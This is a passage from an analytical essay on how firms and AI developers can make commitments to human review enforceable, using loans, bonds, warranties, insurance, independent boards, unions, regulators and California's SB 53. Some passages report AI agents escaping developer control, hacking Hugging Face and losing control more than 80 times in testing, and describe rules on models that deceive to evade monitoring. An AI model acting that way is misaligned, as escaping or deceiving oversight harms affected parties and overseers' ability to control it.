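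The refund firm could also avoid the gap in OpenAI's rule by writing its restart condition in advance. Suppose it promises to suspend automatic refunds above $200 if the catch rate falls below 80%. If it says only that these refunds will resume "when adequate safeguards are in place", the manager will decide what is adequate while customers wait and costs rise. It would do better to state in January that automatic refunds will resume after an outside auditor has run 100 new tests and the reviewers have caught at least 87 of them.

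## Promises backed by money, from loan terms to insurance

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had put up money that it would lose by breaking its framework. Companies that trade with each other often ask for such security. Economists call it a hostage, meaning something of value that one side forfeits if it breaks its promise, like the $5,000 bet in Schelling's house example.

A hostage, meaning something valuable that a firm forfeits if it breaks its promise, makes a breach more expensive and may compensate the other side for the damage. Offering one can also reveal something about the firm's intentions, because a manager who already plans to drop the reviews expects to lose the money. Ideally, the hostage is worth a lot to the firm and nothing to the holder, who would otherwise have a reason to allege a breach that never happened. Money is valuable to whoever holds it, so a contract that uses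 it as a hostage has to specify who receives the forfeited money and who decides whether the firm broke its promise.

### Loan covenants

A company that borrows from a bank usually makes promises beyond repayment, called covenants. For example, it may have to keep its net worth above $1 billion and report the figure every quarter. If its net worth falls below that limit, even by a dollar, the lender can demand the whole loan back at once.

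Lenders rarely go that far, according to Chava and Roberts's *How Does Financing Impact Investment* (2008), which studied American loans made between 1994 and 2005. Instead, lenders use the threat to win concessions such as a higher interest rate, a shorter loan or a say in the company's investment plans. To measure the effect, Chava and Roberts compared companies just above and just below their limits, since a company worth $1.05 billion otherwise differs little from one worth $0.95 billion. Companies cut their capital spending by about 13% after a breach.

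Chava and Roberts found that the harm a breach of loan terms did to a borrower depended on how well the lender knew the company. Quarterly investment fell by 1.7% of capital at companies that had never dealt with their lender before, but by only 0.2% at those with a long-time lender. Because breaches were so common, earlier researchers had suspected that they did little harm.

The refund firm's bank could write a covenant that requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of an auditor's planted tests. If they caught fewer, the bank would have the right to cut off credit. Unlike a fixed penalty, this lets the bank look into the cause before deciding what to do. The contract would have to define the catch rate exactly. Chava and Roberts restricted their study to covenants with standard accounting definitions, because a word like "debt" can mean long-term debt in one contract and total debt in another.

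But a bank mainly wants its money back. Ending the reviews would let through another $108,000 of bad refunds a quarter, too little to threaten the loan of a retailer large enough to pay 1,000 refunds a day. The bank would have little reason to insist on the covenant, and each renegotiation of the loan would give it a chance to relax it. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements between American public companies and their lenders. In 75% of them, and in 96% of those longer than three years, the two sides changed the amount, interest rate or length of the loan before it was due. These counts leave out amendments that altered only a covenant, so they probably understate how often terms change. Roberts reports in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that lender and borrower renegotiate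 the typical bank loan every nine months.

Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations that Roberts and Sufi found were connected to a breach or a missed payment. Most followed changes in the borrower's finances, in credit markets or in the offers available from other lenders. A bank might therefore drop the review covenant to keep a customer that a rival bank is trying to win over, whether or not the reviews work.

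The original contract still matters because it influences who has to ask for a change. On some loans in the study, the interest rate rose automatically as the borrower's cash flow fell. The borrower then had to ask the lender for relief, which it would not have needed to do with a fixed rate. A refund firm whose interest rate rose whenever its catch rate fell would also have to ask its lender for relief.

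### Bonds that cost more after a missed target

Sustainability-linked bonds have worked roughly this way since 2018. A company borrows from investors and names a target, usually for its greenhouse gas emissions. If it has not met the target by a set date, it pays a higher interest rate until the bond matures. The usual increase is a quarter of a percentage point.

The Italian energy company Enel promised to cut the direct emissions from its power generation to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023, but only reached 160. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* put the extra interest at roughly €83 million in total, the largest penalty in the market up to then. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That may well be a fair explanation, but Enel still had to pay, whereas Air New Zealand also cited outside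 causes and simply withdrew its target.

Enel had also tied a €13.5 billion credit line to the target, but missing it raised the interest rate by only 5 basis points. Even if Enel had borrowed the full amount, the increase would have cost €6.75 million a year, compared with about €25 million on the bonds. Bloomberg's *Enel Faces Higher Rate on €13.5 Billion Loan After Emission Miss* (2024) explains that banks hesitate to charge more because they offer cheap credit lines to win more lucrative business from the same customers.

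Before Enel missed its target, the energy research institute IEEFA said that paying higher interest on the bonds would be insignificant to the company's finances. Bondholders gained from the increase, and on the day Enel announced it, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond with no link to the target. Investors will collect such a penalty, but they have little financial reason to want a company to meet its target.

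*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) shows in a formal model that an issuer has a financial reason to meet its target only if the penalty is large enough compared with the cost of meeting it. Many penalties look too small. In *Who pays for sustainability*, Kölbel and Lambillon (2022) compared 145 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. Investors accepted lower interest on the linked bonds, which saved the average issuer $7.1 million, while the average penalty for missing the target was $4.1 million. An issuer could therefore miss its target, pay the penalty and still be $3 million ahead. But for bonds issued in 2022, they found no significant interest saving.

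Berrada and colleagues object that some of the lower interest only reflects the chance that investors will be paid more later. Feldhutter (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, allowed for that chance and found an advantage of only 1–2 basis points. Yet for 36% of the bonds in Berrada and colleagues' sample, investors paid so much that the issuer would have gained even if it were certain to pay the penalty.

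The same study contains the best evidence in favour of these bonds. Companies that issued one went on to cut their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that had not. This is encouraging, but companies that already planned deep cuts had the most reason to issue a linked bond.

Issuers can also shrink the total penalty, without changing its advertised rate, by setting a later target date. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined 208 bonds. The target date fell 57% of the way through the bond's life on average for bonds with a penalty, compared with 36% for bonds that rewarded success. On a ten-year bond of $100 million, a 25-basis-point penalty costs $1.6 million if it starts at the earlier point and about $1.1 million if it starts at the later one. Bonds with larger penalties tended to have later dates.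 Some issuers can avoid the penalty altogether. An analysis of 111 bonds, reported in InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*, found that issuers could repay a quarter of them before any penalty began, and that some contracts let issuers adjust their targets after selling the bond.

Larger penalties may be hard to sell because, as Lefournier (2023) argues, they suit neither issuers nor investors. The market is already shrinking, with linked bonds down 24% in 2025, according to industry estimates cited by Beaudoin (2026).

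The usual penalty would be far too small to deter the refund firm from ending its reviews. Ending them would save about $360,000 a year, and the firm would have to issue $144 million of bonds for a 25-basis-point increase to cost that much.

### Warranties and promises to customers

A firm can also promise to pay for the harm itself, whatever caused it. Take the payroll firm described earlier, whose reviews cost $90,000 a quarter and spare employees $200,000 of harm from late wages. If the firm guarantees to compensate them in full, it bears the $200,000 cost. Even a manager with a β of 0.7, who treats that later cost as $140,000, will keep the reviews. Nobody has to inspect the reviewers, and the firm can replace them as soon as it finds a better check. But the employees have to notice the error and file a claim. If only half of them do, the manager treats the cost as $70,000 and drops the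 reviews.

Mercedes-Benz made a similar promise about automated driving in March 2022, when it accepted liability for crashes caused by malfunctions in its Drive Pilot system, according to WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology*. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road under certain conditions but requires them to take over when asked. The company's own legal explanation is narrower than the announcement, saying that liability depends on the individual case. Drivers and owners are liable if the driver was careless, and the manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective, just as with a conventional car. On that reading, the promise added little to what the law already required.

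In May 2026, the Chinese carmaker BYD went further and promised to pay for at-fault crashes in China that occur while its God's Eye system is driving in a city. Browne Jacobson's *BYD takes on crash liability for God's Eye* explains that the guarantee covers repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries, with no upper limit. But it lasts only a year and applies only if the driver used the system in line with regulations, so BYD and the driver could still dispute whether it covers a particular crash.

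A vendor of AI agents could use a condition like BYD's to hold its customers to a review threshold. The vendor might guarantee to pay for the agent's errors only while the customer has a person check every refund above $200. A customer that raised the threshold to $2,000 would lose the guarantee that day.

A seller can escape a warranty by withdrawing the product. Mercedes replaced Level 3 with a driver-assistance system in the 2026 S-Class in the United States, WardsAuto reports. BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. S&P Global (2026) points to cost and weak demand, so liability may have had little to do with these decisions, but they still put responsibility back on the driver. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) describes a draft law that would make carmakers liable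 whenever a Level 3 system is on, but a carmaker could still choose not to sell one. An AI vendor could shift responsibility in a similar way by having its agent only recommend refunds, for an employee to approve. The employee might approve them without reading them and would still take the blame for the errors.

A service contract can instead promise the review itself. Suppose a payroll firm promises 50 clients that a person will check every payment above $5,000, and agrees to take 10% off each client's $2,000 monthly fee if it doesn't. The checks cost the firm $20,000 a month. If it skips them and every client claims the discount, it gives up $10,000 in fees and is still $10,000 better off. A right to cancel at once would be a stronger deterrent, because losing ten clients would cost the firm $20,000 in fees every month. To know when to cancel, clients would need access to the approval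 records, including the time spent on each case. This arrangement suits payroll because the clients want the checks.

### Insurance

An insurer that pays for an agent's errors wants the firm to prevent them, but being insured gives the firm less reason to do so, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can make customers bear part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, monitor them, and refuse claims from those who break the policy's terms. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the article.

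These methods differ in how well they would protect a review threshold. Suppose the refund firm's insurer tests the reviews and adds the $108,000 of extra claims to the premium as soon as they stop. The increase exceeds the $90,000 saved on reviewers, so the manager will keep the reviews. If the increase comes only when the policy is renewed, a present-biased manager may drop them, much as such a manager would overpay for a waiver billed later.

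The threat of refused claims is a weak deterrent when losses are rare. Suppose the policy also covers a $1 million fraud that has a 1% chance of happening each quarter, and the insurer will not pay if the firm has stopped its reviews. Stopping would then cost the firm an average of $10,000 a quarter in lost coverage, a ninth of what it saves on reviewers. A small firm that could not survive the loss might take the threat more seriously.

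A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, creates a different gap. If the deductible is $1,000 per refund, the insurer pays nothing for bad refunds between $200 and $1,000, so it has no reason to care whether anyone reviews them.

Scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. Supporters have documented insurers that enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research. Critics have found others that underpriced risks to gain market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. An insurer can also profit without preventing any harm, as long as its premiums cover the claims. The refund firm's insurer could let the firm stop its reviews and charge a higher premium to cover any added claims.

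Trout concludes that insurers can add most for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because the company may be unable to pay for the damage and its managers tend to underestimate the danger. Insurers can add much less for small risks and for accidents caused by a company's products, because market pressure already reinforces the threat of being sued. Since insurance policies typically exclude such catastrophes, Trout proposes legally requiring leading AI developers to buy catastrophe cover. The requirement is meant to lead to a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. By the same reasoning, insurance is a poor tool for the refund firm's everyday errors. It suits a payroll agent better if one mistake could send a month's wages to the wrong accounts.

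### A bond for the refund firm

The table applies the five tests of a promise to these tools.

| | Can others see a breach? | Does breach cost enough? | Does the enforcer want the promise kept? | Is it hard to weaken? | Can it adapt to evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loan covenant** | The lender can, from regular reports | Yes, if the lender cuts credit | Only if losses threaten repayment | No | Yes |
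| **Linked bond** | Yes | Rarely | No, investors gain from a miss | Only if the firm can't repay early or change the target | Yes, if the target is a catch rate |
| **Warranty** | Only if victims notice the harm | Yes, if they claim | Yes | No, the seller can withdraw the product | Yes |
| **Service contract** | Only with access to records | Yes, if clients can leave | Payroll clients do | No, the client can waive it | With the client's consent |
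| **Insurance** | Only if the insurer tests | Yes, if the premium rises at once | Mostly for large losses | Until renewal | Yes |

Lenders, investors and insurers have other reasons to deal with the firm, and those reasons can lead them to neglect the reviews. The firm could avoid this by posting a performance bond, which exists only to back the promise. The firm deposits its own money with a bank and loses part of it each time it breaks the promise.

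Suppose the firm promises that its checks will catch at least 80 of the auditor's 100 planted tests each quarter. The firm would be most tempted to stop reviewing altogether, which would save $360,000 a year. An auditor who tests every quarter is certain to detect that, so a deposit slightly above $360,000 would deter a patient manager. For a manager with a β of 0.7, the deposit has to exceed $360,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $514,000. The firm would forfeit a quarter of it, about $129,000, after each failed quarter.

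A deposit of about $303,000, four times the quarterly penalty worked out earlier, would deter the manager from doubling the reviewers' caseloads instead, so the larger figure covers this case too. These sums leave out the bad refunds that review prevents, because an insurer or a later manager may bear those losses. They also leave out competition from rivals. If faster refunds would bring in another $60,000 of profit a quarter, the deposit would have to rise to about $857,000.

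If the auditor tested in only half of the quarters, chosen at random, the deposit would have to double to just over $1 million. Testing every quarter is cheaper. If the firm borrows at 8% and the deposit earns 4%, tying up $514,000 costs about $21,000 a year, while four rounds of tests take about $4,000 of reviewers' time. The reviews are worth $72,000 a year more than they cost, so if the firm would otherwise have dropped them, the bond is worthwhile as long as the auditor charges less than about $47,000 a year. Careful reviewers almost never fail a test of this size, so bad luck adds little to the cost.

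The forfeited money should go to charity, as in the Philippine experiments, and the auditor and the bank should receive only a fixed fee. If the bank picks the charity at random from a long list after each failure, the firm won't know which charity to bargain with beforehand. Any change to the agreement should require the auditor's consent and take 90 days. The firm should also charge each forfeit immediately to the budget that pays the reviewers. Otherwise, the manager could take credit for the savings while the rest of the firm paid the penalty.

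Under the bond, the firm could use an automated check instead of human reviewers and keep its deposit, as long as the check catches at least 80 of the tests.

However, a firm determined to stop reviewing would lose the whole deposit after four failed quarters. It would have paid more than it saved in that year, but it would keep all the savings after that. A three-year promise would need either a deposit three times as large or a duty to refill it, and somebody would have to enforce that duty.

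## Promises enforced by boards, monitors and law

After a breach, someone has to make the firm replenish its bond. A firm can also let someone else set the review threshold, choosing a person who gains nothing from raising it. Economists call this delegation. The best-known account is Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), which introduced the strict central banker mentioned earlier in connection with escape clauses.

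### Choosing someone who isn't tempted

In a simple version of Rogoff's model, inflation (π) raises output only if it is higher than people expected, and random shocks also move output up or down. Society wants output to be k above its normal level. Its loss is (output − k)² + aπ², where output is measured from its normal level and a is how much society dislikes inflation. People know that the government is tempted to create surprise inflation, so they expect higher inflation, and society gets higher prices and, on average, no extra output.

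If the banker gives inflation a weight of b, average inflation is k/b and output absorbs a share b/(1 + b) of every shock. A stricter banker therefore lowers average inflation but makes output absorb more of each shock. With a = 1, k = 1 and shocks with a variance of 1, society's expected loss is 2.5 if the banker shares its preferences and 2 if the banker cares only about inflation. The loss is lowest, at about 1.73, when the banker dislikes inflation roughly 3.2 times as much as society does.

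The refund firm has less need of an officer who overvalues review, because its main problem is the manager's impatience. In the earlier staff-hours example, an officer who gave later losses their full weight would choose 50 hours of review on an average day, as the owners prefer. On the busiest day the officer would sensibly drop to 40 hours, whereas the best fixed floor held the manager to 46. If the officer overvalued review by 25%, perhaps because the board blames officers for fraud but never for slow refunds, the owners would still do slightly better than with the manager and a floor. At 30%, they would do slightly worse.

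McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only relocates the problem. A government that wants inflation can dismiss its central banker, so the appointment binds the government only as long as it chooses to leave the banker alone. For a firm, who can overrule, defund or replace the officer responsible for reviews therefore matters more than the officer's title.

### Public benefit companies and Anthropic's trust

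Some companies build a purpose other than profit into their legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main company. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. An employee whose wages arrive late because a payroll firm's AI agent failed could not sue the firm under this law. The legal form therefore protects directors who want to spend money on review but does little to make other directors do so.

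Anthropic added a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the current safety policy, Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers. It must also commission a review of a risk report if the trust asks for one, although that review may stay private. The trust can also declare that a public report omits too much for readers to judge it. If that report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research, Anthropic must then get an outside review.

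The strongest power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is its vote, alongside the board's, on risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats these reports as a special case. But the trust has no veto over the policy itself, so if it refused to approve a report, the board could remove the requirement for its approval.

The trust could still resist, though more slowly, by replacing directors who ignored it. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its members' consent. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The review would expose a skipped approval, but the reviewers do not judge whether the decisions were safe.

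### Ben & Jerry's independent board

An older arrangement of this kind, at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, has been tested harder. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the contract created an independent board responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The directors largely chose their own successors, so Unilever could not simply fill the board with its own allies.

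In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever disagreed, and in 2022 sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, arguing that the decision was the board's to make. A federal judge refused to halt the sale because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December.

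The two companies were in court again by November 2024, when Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of blocking its public statements about Gaza. Ben & Jerry's later alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive over its activism without the consultation the contract required. Unilever denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which had recently separated from Unilever and taken over the brand, introduced term limits that made the chair of Ben & Jerry's board ineligible to continue.

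The board kept its position for over two decades, and could make an override expensive and public. But Unilever controlled the assets, so it could act first and leave the board to seek a remedy. A refund firm's oversight committee would have the same weakness if the manager held the password to the settings file. The committee would be much stronger if the software required its key to raise the threshold, because the manager would then be the one who had to sue.

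### Contracts with the people who do the checking

Employees have a direct interest in a promise to keep people involved. Union contracts on American freight railways have long required a conductor as well as an engineer on most trains. In 2014 BNSF, one of the largest railways, proposed one-person crews on lines equipped with positive train control, which automatically stops a train if the engineer misses a signal. The union's negotiators accepted the deal, but its members voted it down and the conductors stayed.

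Workers notice immediately when a colleague is missing, which outsiders cannot do. Under railway labor law, union contracts remain in force until the two sides change them, so the employer can't wait for them to expire. The union members' vote served as a second approval, which makes a waiver harder to buy.

A union, however, defends jobs whether or not they prevent accidents. The federal railway regulator dropped a proposed crew-size rule in 2019 because it lacked evidence that one-person crews were less safe, then required two people on most trains in 2024. If the refund firm's contract required 100 human reviews a day, the firm would have to keep paying for them even after an automated check had made them worthless. It could guarantee the reviewers' employment rather than their task, and move them to other work once a replacement check had passed the outside tests. The reviewers would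 then have less reason to oppose a better check, though they might also resist a worse one less.

A limit on each reviewer's caseload may be the most useful term. Reviewers want the limit because it benefits them, they know at once if the manager breaks it, and it protects the attention each refund receives.

### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Regulators can impose a limit that lasts until a company has repaired its controls. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Wells Fargo had to submit plans to improve board oversight and risk management, carry them out and pass an independent review. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

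The Federal Reserve judged Wells Fargo's recovery, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume work. A monitor can also allow an exception without giving up the rule. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo exceed the cap to make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic, on condition that the bank gave up the benefits of that lending. If the manager of a refund firm had to give up the benefits of an exception, the manager would have no reason to invent an emergency.

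A cap on growth costs little at first. Suppose a monitor limits the refund firm's agent to 1,000 refunds a day until the reviews work again, demand grows by 5% a quarter, and every refund the agent can't handle costs $3 more. After four quarters, the cap costs the firm about $58,000 a quarter. The cost doesn't reach the $90,000 saved by ending the reviews until the sixth quarter. A present-biased manager might put up with the cap for a long time, and a shrinking firm could ignore it. Sending every large refund back to human staff would become expensive sooner.

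Wells Fargo accepted its order only after a scandal, so the cap is much better evidence of what can hold a firm to a standard than of why a firm would volunteer. A firm that wanted a similar constraint could give a bank or software vendor the contractual right to impose a cap if the firm's tests failed.

### Meta's automated privacy reviews

Orders can also let a firm change what counts as review. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, fined Facebook, now Meta, $5 billion over privacy violations. An accompanying 20-year order requires the company to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launching it and to document the result. An independent assessor examines the privacy programme every two years.

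In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complex issues.

Meta may be right that people were wasting time on trivial changes, but the teams launching a product would supply the answers that decide whether an expert sees it, and they want to launch. Every launch could still have a documented review while specialists read 90% fewer cases, so checking for completed forms would not reveal the problem. An assessor could submit invented products with hidden privacy problems to test whether they reach a specialist.

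### California makes published promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, and it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and models that evade oversight, but the company chooses the approach.

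*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California relies on developers' expertise to design the safeguards and on public bodies to check their claims. The checking is the weaker part. The State Assembly considered a version of the law that would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internally used models confidential.

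Under SB 53, a developer may loosen its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which seems to allow the explanation to come a month after the change. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material". No one has to approve the change or be told about it in advance. The law therefore makes it risky for a developer to break a promise that is still in force, but easy to withdraw it.

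Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Most of the definition requires actual death, injury or catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A monitor would want to know about near misses like this one.

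### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself over long periods, and that it believed this model could not.

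OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The company therefore interpreted the rule, chose the test and applied it, all around the time it released the model. Its interpretation could still be correct, but a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode found the wording quite clear and thought OpenAI should have followed the framework or changed it beforehand.

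SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but only from its ban on misleading statements. It does not expressly excuse a company that failed to follow its own framework because it misread it. A court may eventually have to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give a company that wrote an ambiguous promise. If companies always get the benefit of the doubt, they have a reason to write vaguely. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

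A second accusation in September concerned a more plainly worded promise. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports for three later releases, including Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control. The company said it was confident it had complied.

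An outsider could make the September allegation without access to OpenAI's computers, by checking whether a table contained four ratings. It also involves much less interpretation than the February allegation. No public penalty under SB 53 has followed either allegation.

Even the maximum fine of $1 million would be small compared with Anthropic's annual revenue, which was approaching $20 billion when Gallagher made the comparison in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The total could grow if each model, or each missing assessment, counted as a separate violation, and the damage to a company's reputation from a finding of guilt might be worse than the fines.

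### Deception law

California's first major case over OpenAI's safety promises cites older laws. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed the company in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, and the caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

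In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. It has since told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI responds that it is being singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not ruled on any of this.

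Unfair competition law can cover statements that SB 53 does not, such as a blog post about monitoring. Its civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but one misleading statement may count as many violations, and 400 violations could bring $1 million in penalties, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Other states have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that the company hid ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026).

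Private groups are suing too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under this California law must show that they themselves lost money or property. That leaves most enforcement to officials who have many other cases to pursue.

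### Rules that reach ordinary deployers

SB 53 imposes no requirements on a business that uses another company's model. MultiState (2025) contrasts it with laws aimed at deployers, the businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers large developers. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them would stop a retailer from raising its threshold to $2,000.

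Deception law applies to the retailer. If its website promises that a person checks every refund above $200 and nobody does, the FTC or a state can act. But if the firm deletes that sentence the day it stops the reviews, the sentence was true for as long as it was posted.

A promise of notice closes part of that gap. If the refund firm promises 90 days' notice of any change, a sudden deletion breaks that promise. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information but began renting it out, then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this without properly telling the people affected. It had to give up the $4,608 it had earned. But a firm that expects at worst to return its profits, and only if it is caught, still gains on average by cheating.

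The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess individuals' credit, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The designers must build the system so that these people can oversee it, and must alert them to the danger of trusting it too readily. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A deployer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

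These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A single firm under pressure cannot loosen a law on its own, but legislators can delay one at an industry's request.

The refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk list. A payroll agent that only calculates and sends wages probably does too, but one that sets pay by judging workers' performance may well be covered. Europe's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, and it often gives that person a right to human intervention. Regulators expect the human to have real authority to change the result. This right helps a person who contests a refusal, but a customer has no reason to contest a refund they weren't owed, so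 the firm's most expensive errors would go unreviewed.

### Whether enforceable promises shrink

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it may promise less. Gallagher makes this case for the Midas Project, using Anthropic as an example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

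The two documents are good evidence that companies separate what they intend from what a court might enforce. The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise is weaker evidence. Anthropic blamed competition, and it had already kept the promise at some distance from SB 53, which applied to the other document.

OpenAI's two frameworks are a partial counterexample, because in one respect it promised more when the promise was enforceable. The framework it wrote for regulators covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, while its older voluntary framework has no assessment for loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI then failed to keep the enforceable promise. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen that law, which it had opposed, after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was already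 under investigation, so it had reasons to look cooperative. It may also prefer strict rules once it expects to bear their costs anyway, because its rivals will then bear them too.

A smaller promise can protect customers more if it is enforceable. Suppose a firm promises to review 100 refunds a day but reviews only 20. Once its promise becomes enforceable, it promises 60 and reviews 60, so its customers are better protected. But if another firm had been reviewing 90 of its promised 100 and also drops to 60, its customers are worse off. Enforcement is therefore most likely to reduce protection at firms that were already keeping their voluntary promises.

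The law can still apply to generous promises that a company puts in a separate document. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, and California's suit relies on OpenAI's general assurances to the public. A company can avoid liability by calling its promises goals, as Anthropic now does with many of its own, but it then has less to show customers who want a guarantee.

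Lawmakers could keep frameworks from becoming empty by setting minimum contents. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that leaving the contents open is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to know the best standards. Gallagher answers that experts outside the companies could write the standards, as an independent board does for American accounting. Ball's concern applies more to catastrophic risks that no one has yet measured than to refunds. For refunds, an outside body could require a caseload limit and quarterly planted tests without deciding how a firm should catch fraud.

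### Combining them at the refund firm

The five tests give different results for each of these arrangements.

| | Can others see a breach? | Does breach cost enough? | Does the enforcer want the promise kept? | Is it hard to weaken? | Can it adapt to evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent board or trust** | Its members can, if managers inform them | Only if it can block a decision | Usually | Not if owners can replace it or rewrite its powers | Yes |
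| **Union contract** | Workers can | Often | Yes for staffing, less so for the catch rate | Yes | Slowly |
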